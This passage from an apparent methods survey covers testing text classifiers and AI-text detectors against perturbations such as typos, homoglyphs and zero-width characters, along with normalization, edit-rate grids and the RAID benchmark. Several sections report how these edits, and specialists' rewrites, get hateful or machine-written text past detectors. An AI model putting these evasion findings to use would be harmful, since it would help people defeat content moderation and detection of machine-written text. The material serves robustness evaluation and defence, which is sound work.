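| Decorative fonts | 55.8% | 80.4% |
| Look-alike Unicode letters | 56.3% | 80.3% |
| Punctuation inside words | 48.5% | 60.5% |
| Inserted whitespace | 53.7% | 52.4% |
| Digits and symbols for letters | 52.4% | 53.0% |
| Typos | 61.6% | 61.3% |

Typos appear to be the mildest edit when the text isn't cleaned, but after cleaning they do far more harm than zero-width characters, which do none. The model is the same in both columns, so anyone who ranks techniques by their effect on the classifier has to specify how the text is cleaned before it reaches the model.

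Security specialists who tried to get around the normalizer largely succeeded. They wrote or altered 98 hateful texts, at first from their own knowledge and later with access to the normalizer's code. The classifiers scored 39.5% on average without the normalizer and 41.3% with it. Many of the texts contained typos or digits in place of letters, which the normalizer doesn't handle.

The result for invisible characters on the 2022 classifiers also holds in newer tests. Shill and Nandi inserted zero-width characters into human-written texts, and a simple detector based on word probabilities then flagged 98% of them as machine-written. After cleaning, it flagged 1%, the same as before the attack. Cleaning restored all nine detectors to their performance on unaltered text. Shill and Nandi ask researchers to report whether they cleaned the input, because otherwise results for these attacks measure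 the preprocessing more than the detector.

Cleaning at the wrong stage can do harm. Mady, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DeBERTa-ConPara*, trained one version of a detector on raw text and another on cleaned text, then tested both with and without cleaning. They set the threshold so that the detector flagged 1% of human texts:

| Training text | Machine texts detected, raw test | Machine texts detected, cleaned test |
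|---|---|---|
| Cleaned | 79.5% | 94.5% |
| Raw | 93.8% | 96.6% |

The training data included attacked copies of many texts. In a sample of 1,892, cleaning turned 35.4% into duplicates of others, so the detector lost the examples that could have taught it to cope with the attacks. It then did badly on attacked texts that had not been cleaned. Nearly all of the improvement that Mady and colleagues report came from two of the benchmark's twelve kinds of text. Those were texts with homoglyphs, where detection rose from 11% to 97%, and texts with zero-width spaces, where it rose from 1% to 97%.

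A tester who runs a downloaded model without its owner's text cleaning may therefore find a weakness that the deployed system lacks. A tester can also make the opposite mistake by using a library that cleans text by default and crediting the model with robustness that comes from the cleaning. Cleaning may also remove only some of the characters in a family. *Institutional Books* (2026), a pipeline for scanned books, follows what it calls common practice and removes U+200B, but its description names no other invisible character.

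### Whether the text still deserves its label

A wrong answer on an edited text counts against the classifier only if the original label is still right, which depends partly on whether people can still read the text. *Learning the Legibility of Visual Text Perturbations* (2023) collected people's judgments on visually altered text, such as "εrgo" for "ergo", and trained models to predict them. The best model reached an F1 score of 0.91 in deciding whether a string was legible. (F1 combines the share of legible strings that a model finds with the share of its "legible" predictions that are correct, and 1 is perfect.) Given two altered versions, a model picked the one people found more legible 86% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

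A model of this kind can screen far more edits than people could read. The paper also found that legible edits from its collection lowered language models' performance more than the best-known attacks did, so a tester can get a strong effect while keeping the text legible.

An edit's legibility also depends on the font and the reader. The Unicode Consortium points out that accented letters look like plain ones mainly to people who don't know the accents. Invisible characters sometimes change how the text around them looks. In Farsi, the zero-width non-joiner stops two letters from connecting, and the Unicode Consortium gives the example of a word that means "names" without it and "a letter" with it. Inserting this character at random into Farsi text can therefore change words, and so can a normalizer that always deletes it.

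An edit can leave a text readable but make its original label wrong. For example, g is next to f on a keyboard, so a typo can turn "a fun film" into "a gun film", which no longer praises the film. A legibility rating won't catch this, so testers also need people to label the edited texts.

The risk grows with the edit rate. If each character has a 40% chance of being edited, only about 8% of five-letter words stay intact, and they have two wrong letters on average. Many reviews would no longer express a recognizable opinion. A sentiment classifier could reasonably give such a review a 50% probability of being positive, but the test would count about half of these answers as errors. The test would also count an error when a spam filter lets through an unreadable advertisement, even though the spammer gains little from it.

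Having people relabel the edited messages separates the classifier's mistakes from cases where the edit changed the label a reader would give. In a made-up example, a spam filter correctly labels 95% of clean messages and 75% of heavily edited ones (150 of 200). Readers still give the original label to 160 of the edited messages, and the filter is right on 136 of those, or 85%. About half of the 20-point drop therefore comes from messages whose original labels no longer hold. The tester should also compute accuracy on the clean versions of those 160 messages, which may have been easier to classify from the start.

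This method doesn't work for detectors of machine-written text, because the label describes a text's origin, not its meaning. Typos don't change whether a chatbot wrote an essay, and readers can't reliably tell whether one did. The useful check here is whether a person would still accept the text for its purpose. For example, a student couldn't hand in an essay with every third letter wrong, even if it evaded the detector.

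### A procedure before scoring

The following checks take an afternoon for a typical test, and most of that time goes into reading.

1. **Compare the token sequences.** Take the edited texts as they arrive at the classifier, after the channel and any cleaning. Run the clean and edited versions through the classifier's own tokenizer and compare the token numbers. In Hugging Face's library, the function `normalize_str` also shows the text after normalization, which helps to find the step that removed an edit. An inserted token shifts all later ones, so a program should align the sequences before it counts differences. The share of tokens that differ is one form of the realised edit rate, the amount of change that took place as opposed to the amount the test requested.

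2. **Count the texts left unchanged.** Some contain nothing for the script to edit. In Shill and Nandi's data, a misspelling attack left 22% of the texts as they were, and an attack on numbers left 47%. Unchanged texts get unchanged scores and dilute the average. If 47% are unchanged and accuracy falls by 4 points overall, it has fallen by about 7.5 points among the texts that the script edited (4 ÷ 0.53). Texts that the script changed but the normalizer restored need a separate count, because they are evidence about the cleaning.

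3. **Read a sample.** Fifty texts are enough to find most gross errors, such as empty boxes where a font lacks a character, broken links or five edits in one word. The reader should use the same kind of screen and app as the intended recipient.

4. **Have a sample relabeled.** The people who do this should not see the original text or its label. Some clean texts should be mixed in, since readers disagree with the given labels even without edits. If none of 100 edited texts changes its label, the true share of changed labels could still be as high as 3% (at 95% confidence), and with 50 texts the limit is about 6%. That is too coarse to interpret a drop of 2 points but good enough for a drop of 20. If there is time to relabel texts at only one strength, it should be the highest in the test, where the labels are most likely to fail.

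## Choosing strengths, and why one is not enough

After confirming that the edits reach the classifier, a tester has to decide how many to make. Some testers pick a single rate. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026), an audit of small decision models, gives its main typo result at a rate of 20%. When judging whether one sentence follows from another, the smallest model changed 17% of its labels, and the most resilient of the larger ones changed 5%. These figures can't be used to predict the effect of a quarter as many typos, because harm need not grow in proportion to the number of edits.

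### Why twice the edits can do five times the harm

Suppose a script edits each letter of a text with probability $p$ and decides on every letter separately. It then hits a six-letter word with probability

$$h(p) = 1-(1-p)^6$$

Suppose a spam filter relies on three such words in a message and changes its label only when the script hits all three. The label then changes with probability $h(p)^3$. The table compares this filter with a more fragile one, which changes its label when the script hits at least one of the three words.

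| Rate per letter | A given word is hit | Flips if all three hits are needed | Flips if any one hit is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 26% | 2% | 60% |
| 10% | 47% | 10% | 85% |
| 20% | 74% | 40% | 98% |
| 40% | 95% | 87% | nearly 100% |

When a flip needs all three hits, raising the edit rate from 5% to 10% multiplies the number of flips by more than five, while raising it from 20% to 40% only about doubles the number. At very low rates $h(p)$ is close to $6p$, so the number of flips grows with the cube of the rate, and doubling the rate multiplies the flips by eight. When any one hit is enough, most of the flips have happened by 5% and further edits add few more.

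The calculation assumes that the three hits are independent, which is true if the script treats every letter separately but not if it bunches its edits. In the extreme case, a burst of typos hits either all three words or none, and the flip rate equals the hit rate. At a strength of 5%, that is 26% instead of 2%. The model also assumes that any edit ruins a word and that the rest of the message has no effect. It helps explain the shapes of curves but can't be used to predict the numbers for a real filter.

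A measurement at one strength is a poor guide to the effect at other strengths. At 20% typos, 17% of labels changed. If the curve has the shape of the "all three" column, about 0.8% would change at 5% typos. If harm is proportional to the typo rate, about 4% would change, and if the curve had already flattened out by 5%, 17% would. The highest estimate is about 20 times the lowest, and all of them fit the published result.

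By the same arithmetic, the ranking of two filters can reverse as the rate changes. A filter might rely on a single six-letter word in 40% of messages and on nothing the script can damage in the rest. It would flip on 11%, 19%, 30% and 38% of messages at rates of 5%, 10%, 20% and 40%. That is worse than the filter that needs three hits at the two lower rates, but better at the two higher ones. The curves cross at about 15%, so a tester could make either filter look better by choosing the rate.

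### BERT against a model that reads images

A reversal of this kind appears in *Beyond Clean Accuracy*, which compares BERT with PIXEL, the model that processes text as an image. Both models were trained on clean text, and typos were added with MulTypo, whose rate is the number of typos per word. The SST-2 task is to label sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. The MNLI task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The table gives accuracy in percent.

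| Typo rate | SST-2, BERT | SST-2, PIXEL | MNLI, BERT | MNLI, PIXEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 92.3 | 85.5 | 76.2 | 62.2 |
| 5% | 89.9 | 85.2 | 73.7 | 60.9 |
| 10% | 87.5 | 85.1 | 69.0 | 61.1 |
| 20% | 84.2 | 81.7 | 65.5 | 60.5 |
| 40% | 73.5 | 82.6 | 58.1 | 57.8 |

On SST-2, BERT leads by 2.5 points at 20% typos and trails by 9.1 points at 40%. Linear interpolation would put the crossover at about 24%, but the paper has no measurement there. On MNLI, BERT stays ahead, but its lead shrinks from 14.0 points to 0.3.

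The paper also measured input length. At 40% typos, BERT received 29.8% more tokens on SST-2 and 29.1% more on MNLI. PIXEL, which divides an image of the text into patches, received about 1% fewer patches, probably because deleted letters shorten the text slightly. These changes fit the accuracy results, but the models differ in too many other ways for the comparison to isolate the cause.

Whether the ranking reverses also depends on what the tester measures. PIXEL loses less accuracy than BERT at all four typo rates on both tasks. At 40% typos, it loses 3.5% of its clean accuracy on SST-2, against 20.4% for BERT, and 7.2% on MNLI, against 23.7%. But someone choosing which model to deploy for film reviews cares about the accuracy that remains, and the ranking by that measure changes with the typo rate.

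BERT's curve on SST-2 is nearly straight, with a loss of 0.4 to 0.5 points for each percentage point of typos up to 40%. Real test sets mix texts whose classification depends on one word with texts that contain more evidence than the classifier needs, and this mixture can smooth out the bends seen in the worked model. RoBERTa's curve is less even. The model lost 0.6 points at 5% typos, which would scale proportionally to 4.8 points at 40%, but it lost 7.8.

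PIXEL's accuracy rises slightly in two cases when the typo rate increases. It goes from 81.7% to 82.6% on SST-2 when the rate rises from 20% to 40%, and from 60.9% to 61.1% on MNLI when the rate rises from 5% to 10%. The extra typos are unlikely to have caused these gains. The paper's SST-2 development set has 872 sentences, so 0.9 points is about eight sentences, and a different random draw of typos could easily account for that.

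The paper tested six other models, and the ranking of some of them also changes with the typo rate. BERT beats its multilingual version on SST-2 at 10% typos (87.5% to 86.7%) but not at 20% (84.2% to 85.1%). On MNLI, the order of the same two models reverses between 20% and 40%. But RoBERTa was the most accurate of all eight models at every rate on both tasks, so testing at any one rate would have been enough to find the best model.

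A flat curve can also mean that the model was weak to begin with. The smallest PIXEL model lost only 0.5 points on MNLI at 40% typos, less than any other model, but its clean accuracy was 36.4% on a task where guessing gives about 33%. The paper warns against reading such a small change as useful robustness. PIXEL's training was also unreliable. The curves in the table come from a run that went well, but in a separate experiment, two of ten runs on SST-2 ended at about 68% on clean text, while the other eight reached 86% to 88%.

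The ranking of techniques, like the ranking of models, can change with strength. Zhao and colleagues compared three sources of typos on a multilingual version of MNLI, using one model from Google's Gemma family. At a 10% rate, MulTypo's typos did the most harm, leaving an accuracy of 55.8%, and real misspellings from Wikipedia's edit history did the least, leaving 57.7%. At 70% the order reversed, with an accuracy of 43.2% for MulTypo and 38.8% for the Wikipedia misspellings. The 1.9-point gap at 10% could be due to chance, but a tester with only those results would have no reason to expect a 4.4-point gap in the other direction at 70%.

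### A homoglyph curve that goes flat

*Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* replaced letters in machine-written texts with look-alike characters at five rates and counted how many texts its RoBERTa-based detector then missed. The detector missed none of the unedited texts.

| Letters replaced | Texts missed | Mean detector score | Replacements per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 13% | 0.868 | 14.6 |
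| 10% | 32% | 0.682 | 29.7 |
| 15% | 40% | 0.600 | 45.1 |
| 20% | 41% | 0.590 | 60.2 |
| 30% | 41% | 0.584 | 89.3 |

The curve rises steeply up to 15% and then flattens. The number of replacements per text doubled between 15% and 30%, so the script had not run out of letters to replace. A tester who knew only the result at 5% and assumed that misses grow in proportion to strength would predict that the detector misses 78% of texts at 30%, nearly twice the true figure. A tester who made the same assumption from the result at 30% would predict that it misses 7% of texts at 5%, about half the true figure.

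At each rate, the mean score is almost exactly the share of texts that the detector still catches (0.868 and 87%, 0.682 and 68%, 0.600 and 60%). This suggests that nearly every text scores close to either 0 or 1. The scores of about 40% of the texts seem to fall to near 0 after a moderate number of replacements, while the rest stay high however many letters change. The made-up filter that relies on one word in 40% of messages has a plateau for the same reason.

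The paper doesn't establish what separates the two groups. The difference may be the source of the text, though this is only a guess. The dataset draws equally on five sources, including Wikipedia, Reddit and scientific abstracts, so a detector that failed on two sources and worked on the other three would miss about 40%. A tester who finds a plateau can check this explanation by splitting the results by source.

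BERT's typo curves have no such plateau. On SST-2, more than half of the loss comes between typo rates of 20% and 40%. The contrast may be partly due to range, since replacing 15% of letters affects about 62% of six-letter words, whereas the typo test stopped at 40 typos per 100 words. *From Adversarial Arms Race to Model-centric Evaluation* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2023) reports tests with typos in up to 60% of characters. RoBERTa's average accuracy on SST-2 fell from 95.3% to 84.5% at 10%, 73.5% at 20%, 60.6% at 40% and 54.4% at 60%. This curve also flattens, but here the reason is that accuracy is already close to the 50% or so expected from guessing.

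The 41% plateau comes from one detector and is not evidence of a general limit on homoglyphs. *SilverSpeak* (2024) attacked seven detectors of machine-written text and measured the correlation between their labels and the correct ones. Homoglyphs reduced this correlation to about zero for all seven, but at different replacement percentages. A test at a single percentage could therefore have found some detectors still working and others already useless.

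The plateau also depends on the detector's decision threshold. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* compares two thresholds: homoglyphs got 30% of texts past the detector at the default of 0.5 and 97% at 0.9999. The attack explains almost none of the 97%, because at 0.9999 the detector caught only 1.2% of machine-written texts even without homoglyphs. At the default threshold, however, the detector wrongly flagged 76.3% of human-written scientific abstracts. Papers that publish such curves should therefore report the threshold and the detector's errors on clean text.

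### Robustness curves and rankings that depend on the threshold

The idea of plotting robustness against strength has a precise form in research on adversarial examples, inputs that someone has altered slightly to cause an error. Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Curves*, defined the robustness curve of a classifier $f$ as

$$R(\varepsilon) = P\big(\text{some } x' \text{ with } d(x,x') \le \varepsilon \text{ has } f(x') \ne y\big)$$

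Here $d$ measures the distance between the original input $x$ and a changed version $x'$, $y$ is the correct label, and $\varepsilon$ is the largest change allowed. At $\varepsilon = 0$ the curve gives the error on clean inputs. It cannot fall as $\varepsilon$ grows, because every change allowed at a smaller limit is also allowed at a larger one. Göpfert and colleagues call the curve the margin curve if its definition compares $f(x')$ with the classifier's clean label $f(x)$ instead of $y$. The margin curve starts at zero and gives the share of inputs whose predicted label a change of at most $\varepsilon$ can flip.

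An input's breaking strength is the size of the smallest change that causes a wrong label. The curve $R(\varepsilon)$ can also be read as the share of inputs with a breaking strength of at most $\varepsilon$. If all inputs broke at the same strength, the curve would be a single step, so a gradual curve means that breaking strengths are spread out.

In *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020) used these curves to argue against testing at a single value of $\varepsilon$. Of the 22 papers on adversarial robustness they looked at from three leading machine-learning conferences, 12 gave results for only one value. They mainly object that the ranking of classifiers at one value may not hold at another, even a slightly larger one.

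One of their examples uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs, and measures a change by the largest difference in any color value, in steps of 1/255. With changes of up to 1/255, a classifier trained on attacked images misclassified 38% of the photographs, and one trained with a method called robust loss misclassified 43%. At 4/255 the error rates were 68% and 57%, and at 8/255 they were 92% and 73%. Of four robustly trained classifiers, the one trained on attacked images had the lowest error at the smallest limit and the highest at the largest. All three limits are within the range that papers on this dataset normally use.

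Risse and colleagues also proved that, for any two finite lists of limits with no value in common, one can construct data and two classifiers such that one classifier has the lower error at every limit in the first list and the other has the lower error at every limit in the second. So even a test at five strengths cannot, by itself, rule out that the classifiers' ranking reverses at strengths in between.

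However, because these curves never fall, a tester can often rule out a crossing between two neighboring strengths on the grid. If classifier A's error at the higher strength is below classifier B's error at the lower one, A has the lower error throughout the interval. A's error can't rise above its value at the upper end, and B's can't drop below its value at the lower end.

Average-accuracy curves can dip a little, as PIXEL's do, but the rule still works as a rough guide. On SST-2, BERT's error at 10% typos (12.5%) is below PIXEL's at 5% (14.8%), so the curves are unlikely to cross between those rates. The rule doesn't help between 10% and 20%, because BERT's error at 20% (15.8%) is above PIXEL's at 10% (14.9%). BERT has the lower error at both 10% and 20%, but the curves could still cross twice in between.

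### Random edits give a different curve

A curve from random edits shows average-case accuracy at each edit rate. Göpfert and colleagues defined a different curve, which equals one minus the worst-case accuracy if the edits allowed at each strength include all weaker ones. Random edits may miss the smallest harmful edit, so the classifier may get a text wrong at a 10% edit rate but right at 20%.

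The errors in the two kinds of measurement also differ. Risse and colleagues estimated their curves with strong attacks. A successful attack proves that an input can be broken, but a failed one may have missed a change that would break it, so the true curve lies at or above the measured one. Results from random edits fall both above and below the true average.

Chen and colleagues took 1,000 sentences from SST-2 and used typos to make at least 100 edited versions of each at every strength. From these versions they plotted two curves, one of RoBERTa's average accuracy and one of the share of sentences that it labeled correctly in every version.

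| Characters edited | Average accuracy | Correct in every version |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95.3% | 95.3% |
| 5% | 90.1% | 35.5% |
| 10% | 84.5% | 13.5% |
| 20% | 73.5% | 2.1% |
| 30% | 65.5% | 0.4% |

The second column falls by 60 points before the average falls by six. A hundred draws are far from a complete search, so the true worst-case accuracy is probably even lower. The two curves also need different grids of strengths. Steps of 10 points describe the average reasonably well, but they miss most of the worst-case curve, which falls mostly at strengths below 5%.

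Papers use the term "robustness curve" for different kinds of curve. *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs* (2026) uses it for the error under random noise divided by the error on clean inputs, so a value of 2 means twice the clean error. The paper fits these curves with the Gompertz function, an S-shaped curve that rises slowly, then steeply, then levels off. The homoglyph results have roughly that shape, but BERT's typo results on SST-2 look nearly straight, so a tester shouldn't assume an S-shaped curve and fill in missing points from a formula.

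### Building the grid

The following procedure needs about five or six strengths for most techniques.

1. Run the editing script at a rate of zero. The score should match the one on the original files. If it doesn't, the script is changing something else, such as spaces or encoding.
2. Test a low rate that occurs in real text.
3. Test the highest rate at which people can still read the text and would give it the same label.
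4. Add one or two rates between them, each about twice the one before, because curves often bend at the low end.
5. Compare each middle result with a straight line between its neighbors. If the difference is larger than chance would explain, add a point on either side.
6. Use the same texts at every rate. Give each character one random number and edit it whenever that number is below the rate, so that every position edited at 5% is also edited at 10%.

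The last step removes some of the random variation between neighboring points. It requires replacing a given character the same way each time, and it works better for substitutions than for swaps or insertions, which can interfere with each other. Small changes in the wrong direction can still occur, since an extra typo may happen to push a score back over the threshold.

A tester who has no text from the system's own users can base the low rate on published measurements. In *How do people type on mobile devices?* (2019), 37,370 volunteers copied text on a phone or tablet, with an uncorrected error rate of 2.3%. If that figure counts characters, as such error rates usually do, about 13% of six-letter words would contain an error. The lowest rate in *Beyond Semantics*, 5% per character, already changes about 23% of five-letter words, so that paper's evenly spaced grid has no point near the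 2.3% measured on mobile devices.

Real errors are also unevenly spread over texts. *PromptSet* (2024) ran a spelling checker on instructions that programmers had written for language models. Two of its authors checked 200 of the flagged words and found that only 33% to 40% were real errors. The paper therefore estimates that about one instruction in eight contains a typo. A test that puts typos in every text doesn't reproduce this uneven spread, even if its overall typo rate is right. Measuring the rate with a spelling checker and no manual check may also give a result nearly three times too high.

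The highest usable rate depends on the technique. Chen and colleagues had three people judge edited sentences that the model had misclassified, 50 for each technique and strength. With typos in 10% of characters, 94% of the sentences kept their meaning and label, but with typos in 30%, only 26% did. With look-alike characters, 94% still did at a rate of 30%, and 86% at 50%. Random edits probably preserve the meaning and label somewhat more often, because this sample contained only edits that had caused an error. Still, nearly half of the fall in RoBERTa's average typo curve happens above 20%, where many of the original labels may no longer be right.

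Legibility does not limit how many letters can be replaced with perfect look-alikes. *Hijacking Text Heritage* (2026) replaced every letter that had an indistinguishable substitute, partly because there was too little data to choose a lower rate. Replacing every such letter is a sensible maximum for a grid of strengths, but testing only that maximum cannot show how few replacements would have been enough. That number matters to a defender who wants to detect unusual characters by counting them.

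The homoglyph results for the RoBERTa-based detector show how the fifth step works. Suppose the tester starts with strengths of 0% and 30%, at which the detector misses 0% and 41% of texts. A straight line between them predicts 20.5% at a strength of 15%, but the measured figure is 40%, so the curve bends sharply. Testing 20% gives 41%, close to the 40.3% predicted by the line between 15% and 30%, so the upper half needs no more points. In the lower half, testing 10% gives 32% instead of the predicted 27%, and testing 5% then gives 13% instead of 16%. Five runs on edited texts are enough to locate both the rise and the plateau.

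### The case for one fixed rate

Testing a grid of rates takes more computation than testing one, and the difference is large when many models are compared. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) tested 41 models on 500 user requests, with one random draw for each kind of edit. Each pass over the requests took 20,500 classifications, so four more typo rates would have added 82,000. The single pass was enough to show that typos do more harm than lowercase text, missing punctuation or swapped words, and that clean accuracy is a poor guide to robustness against typos. Qwen2-7B-Instruct had the highest clean accuracy but lost nearly nine times as many points to typos as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. That ratio is imprecise, because a one-point loss is only five of the 500 requests. A tester with limited resources can screen all models at one rate and measure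 full curves only for those that might be chosen.

Tao and colleagues offer another way to reduce the number of test runs. They found that different models often follow the same curve once each score is divided by the model's clean score, so a known curve and a model's clean accuracy can predict its results under noise. This method works best for edits to whole words. Across nine models that represent sentences as lists of numbers, the standard deviation of the results was 2% of their mean for word edits but 14% for character edits. Under character edits, models that share a tokenizer differed much less than models with different tokenizers. The method is therefore more reliable for a new version of a familiar model than for a comparison such as BERT against PIXEL. Clean accuracy failed as a guide in the 41-model test, which is a reason to test at least one strength directly.

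A fixed rate also makes results comparable over time and between papers, if everyone defines and counts edits the same way. But developers can tune a model to a standard test. Risse and colleagues found that the curves of two image classifiers changed slope at about the strength their developers had trained them for, which could be a sign of such tuning. Tao and colleagues showed that training on noisy text can make a model robust at a chosen scale of noise, raising accuracy under noise by up to 19%. If everyone tests at 10% typos, the obvious way to get a good result is to train at 10%. Testing at a second, unannounced rate would help show whether the improvement extends to other rates.

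A single rate is best justified when it is measured from real traffic. An operator who knows how often customers mistype, and wants to know how much those mistakes reduce the classifier's performance today, needs to test only that rate, although replaying the observed distribution of errors over messages is better still. One rate is also enough to check that a new version of a model is no worse than the last under the same conditions. A large drop in performance at a mild rate that leaves the text readable is enough to prove a weakness, regardless of the results at other rates.

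A small drop in performance at one perturbation rate is not enough to show that a classifier is robust in general. Ranking models or techniques also requires testing at several strengths, unless earlier curves have shown that the order stays the same across strengths.

### Curves and summary numbers

People who compare many models often want one number for each. Chen and colleagues compute one by averaging the results at all strengths, with more weight on weak edits, where labels are more likely to be valid. The calculation starts with the result at the highest strength and works down:

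$$V_t = \beta V_{t-1} + (1-\beta)\,\theta_t$$

Here $\theta_t$ is the result at strength number $t$, $V_t$ is the running average, and $\beta$ is 0.5. The result at 5% gets half of the final weight, the result at 10% gets a quarter, the result at 20% gets an eighth, and so on. RoBERTa's average typo curve scores 82.7, and the curve for sentences classified correctly in every version scores 21.4. The paper recommends a smaller $\beta$ for high-stakes uses because it says this emphasizes heavy edits, but in this formula a smaller $\beta$ gives heavy edits less weight.

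The choice of summary can decide a comparison. The next table applies four summaries to the SST-2 results of BERT and PIXEL.

| Summary of accuracy from 5% to 40% typos | BERT | PIXEL |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted toward low rates, with $\beta = 0.5$ | 86.5 | 84.4 |
| Plain mean of the four rates | 83.8 | 83.7 |
| Mean height of the curve, including 0% | 83.4 | 83.2 |
| Accuracy at 40% | 73.5 | 82.6 |

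Depending on the row, BERT is two points ahead, level or nine points behind. The plain mean also depends on which strengths are tested. Without the 5% result, it is 81.7 for BERT and 83.1 for PIXEL. The mean height of the curve, calculated from the area under it, is less sensitive to the spacing of the points, but half of its weight still comes from typo rates between 20% and 40%, which few users of a film-review site would reach. Both means are nearly equal for the two models, which hides a reversal that is easy to see on a plot.

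For someone with a fixed accuracy requirement, a more useful summary is the typo rate at which accuracy drops below it. If a film-review classifier has to be right 80% of the time, BERT meets the requirement up to about 28% typos, by interpolation between the measured points, and PIXEL meets it throughout the tested range. If the requirement is 85%, BERT meets it up to about 18% typos and PIXEL only up to about 10%.

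A tester who knows the mix of texts can take the weights from it. Suppose 80% of reviews have no typos, 15% have typos at the 5% rate and 5% have them at the 10% rate. BERT's expected accuracy is 91.7% and PIXEL's is 85.4%, so BERT is the clear choice, and its collapse at the 40% typo rate doesn't matter unless the mix changes. Readers can repeat this calculation for a different mix only if the tester has published the accuracy at every rate.

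## Comparing techniques run at different strengths

The claim that look-alike characters (homoglyphs) are stronger than typos is meaningful only if it states how many of each the test used. In a text of 100 five-letter words, a script that makes one typo in 20% of the words changes 20 letters, while a script that swaps 20% of the letters for look-alikes changes 100 letters, spread over about 67 words. Both tests could be described as running "at 20%". If the look-alikes do more harm, the reason may be their unfamiliar character codes or the fact that there are five times as many of them.

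Ouyang, MaungMaung and colleagues (2024) compared typos and homoglyphs at different strengths in *Stability Analysis of ChatGPT-based Sentiment Analysis in AI Quality Assurance*. Their typos changed one letter in one word. Their homoglyphs replaced every letter of a word, and they used a sentiment dictionary to choose the words that mattered most. On Amazon reviews, ChatGPT lost 13.1 points of accuracy to typos and 24.1 to homoglyphs, and the paper calls homoglyphs the stronger attack. But on sentences from film reviews, it lost 19.4 points to typos and only 6.5 to homoglyphs. These film-review figures can't come from the 1,101 sentences the paper lists. They match 25 correct answers out of 31 on the original text, 19 with typos and 23 with homoglyphs, so the gap between the two techniques may be four sentences. Even with more data, the tests couldn't separate the effect of the look-alikes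 from the effects of the number of letters changed and the choice of word.

### RAID: eleven techniques, one rate each

The same problem affects *RAID*, a much larger benchmark. Dugan, Hwang and colleagues (2024) collected roughly 2,000 human texts from each of eight sources, including news, recipes and poems. They had 11 language models write counterparts and applied 11 editing techniques to these, producing more than six million texts. They then set each detector's threshold so that the detector wrongly flagged 5% of the human texts, and recorded the share of machine-written texts it caught.

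Each technique has one rate, the share of possible places where it is applied, ranging from 5% for changes of case to 100% for homoglyphs. Dugan and colleagues assumed an attacker who knows nothing about the detector and gets a single try. They also wanted edits that readers wouldn't notice, so they looked through edited texts and chose the rates by hand. They replaced every letter that had a look-alike on their list because untrained readers can't see the difference, and put zero-width spaces in every possible position because most programs don't show them. Misspellings had to be rarer and come from a list of common errors, since a misspelled "the" would arouse suspicion.

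Four of the eleven scripts made every possible edit, although Dugan and colleagues write that the scripts made only a small percentage of them. The techniques also differ in how they choose where to edit. The homoglyph script doesn't have to choose, whereas the misspelling script picks the words that are most predictable according to a small language model, to do more harm.

The next table shows the percentage of machine-written texts that four of the detectors caught. The generators and detectors date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures are mainly of historical interest.

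| Technique | Binoculars | RoBERTa | GPTZero | Originality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.6 | 56.7 | 66.5 | 85.0 |
| Misspellings | 78.0 | 39.5 | 65.1 | 78.6 |
| Deleted articles (a, an, the) | 74.3 | 33.2 | 61.0 | 71.4 |
| Extra spaces between words | 70.1 | 40.1 | 66.2 | 84.9 |
| Synonyms | 43.5 | 79.4 | 61.0 | 96.5 |
| Homoglyphs | 37.7 | 21.3 | 66.2 | 9.3 |

Binoculars, which scores a text by how unpredictable it is under two related language models, lost 41.9 points to homoglyphs and 1.6 to misspellings. The homoglyph script made far more edits, so the table doesn't show that look-alike letters are some 25 times as harmful as spelling errors.

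### How much the edits changed

Li, Chakraborty and Tewari (2026), in *Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination*, measured how many more. They compared 5,149 machine-written texts from RAID with their edited versions, using the tokenizer of Falcon-7B, an open language model. Their measure is one form of the realised edit rate:

$$\rho = \frac{d(T, T')}{\max(|T|, |T'|)}$$

Here $T$ and $T'$ are the token sequences of the original and edited texts, $|T|$ is the length of a sequence, and $d$ is the edit distance between them, meaning the fewest single-token changes (adding, removing or replacing a token) that convert the original into the edited version. The table lists RAID's rates alongside the medians that Li and colleagues found.

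| Technique | RAID's rate | Share of what | Median $\rho$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed numbers | 50% | digits | 0.000 |
| British spelling | 100% | words with a different British form | 0.006 |
| Misspellings | 20% | words with a listed misspelling | 0.012 |
| Deleted articles | 50% | articles | 0.027 |
| Changed case | 5% | tokens | 0.040 |
| Paragraph breaks | 50% | gaps between sentences | 0.051 |
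| Extra spaces | 20% | gaps between words | 0.124 |
| Synonyms | 50% | tokens | 0.183 |
| Paraphrase | 100% | the whole text | 0.613 |
| Homoglyphs | 100% | letters with a look-alike | 0.963 |
| Zero-width spaces | 100% | gaps between characters | 0.984 |

RAID's rate is a very poor guide to how much a text changes. Changing case at a rate of 5% altered more than six times as many tokens as switching to British spelling at 100%. The median for changing numbers is zero because 54% of the texts showed no measured change, many of them presumably because they contain few or no digits.

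At a homoglyph rate of 100%, RAID changes every letter on its list, but not every letter in the text. The eight lowercase letters on the list (a, c, e, i, o, p, x and y) make up about 42% of the letters in ordinary English, so an edit that RAID counts as 100% changes about 42% of letters and 96% of tokens.

The median $\rho$ for homoglyphs is 80 times the median for misspellings. The two ranges don't overlap, since every homoglyph text had a $\rho$ above 0.5 and no misspelled text did. RAID's results therefore can't show which technique does more harm when both change the same number of tokens.

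An unmatched comparison can still settle something when the weaker dose does more harm. GPTZero, a commercial detector, lost 5.5 points to deleted articles and 0.3 to homoglyphs, although the homoglyphs changed about 36 times as many tokens by Falcon's count. Unless homoglyphs would somehow hurt GPTZero more in smaller numbers, deleting articles is the more harmful technique against it at equal strength. (GPTZero may well clean its input, in which case the homoglyphs never reached its model.)

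Extra spaces and synonyms are closer in strength, at 0.124 and 0.183. Binoculars lost 9.5 points to the spaces and 36.1 to the synonyms, a much bigger difference than the number of tokens would suggest. But the RoBERTa detector, which was trained on the output of the older model GPT-2, lost 16.6 points to the spaces and gained 22.7 from the synonyms. Dugan and colleagues suspect that synonyms chosen by a model of GPT-2's generation made the texts more like the detector's training data. A comparison of techniques at matched strength therefore holds only for the detector tested.

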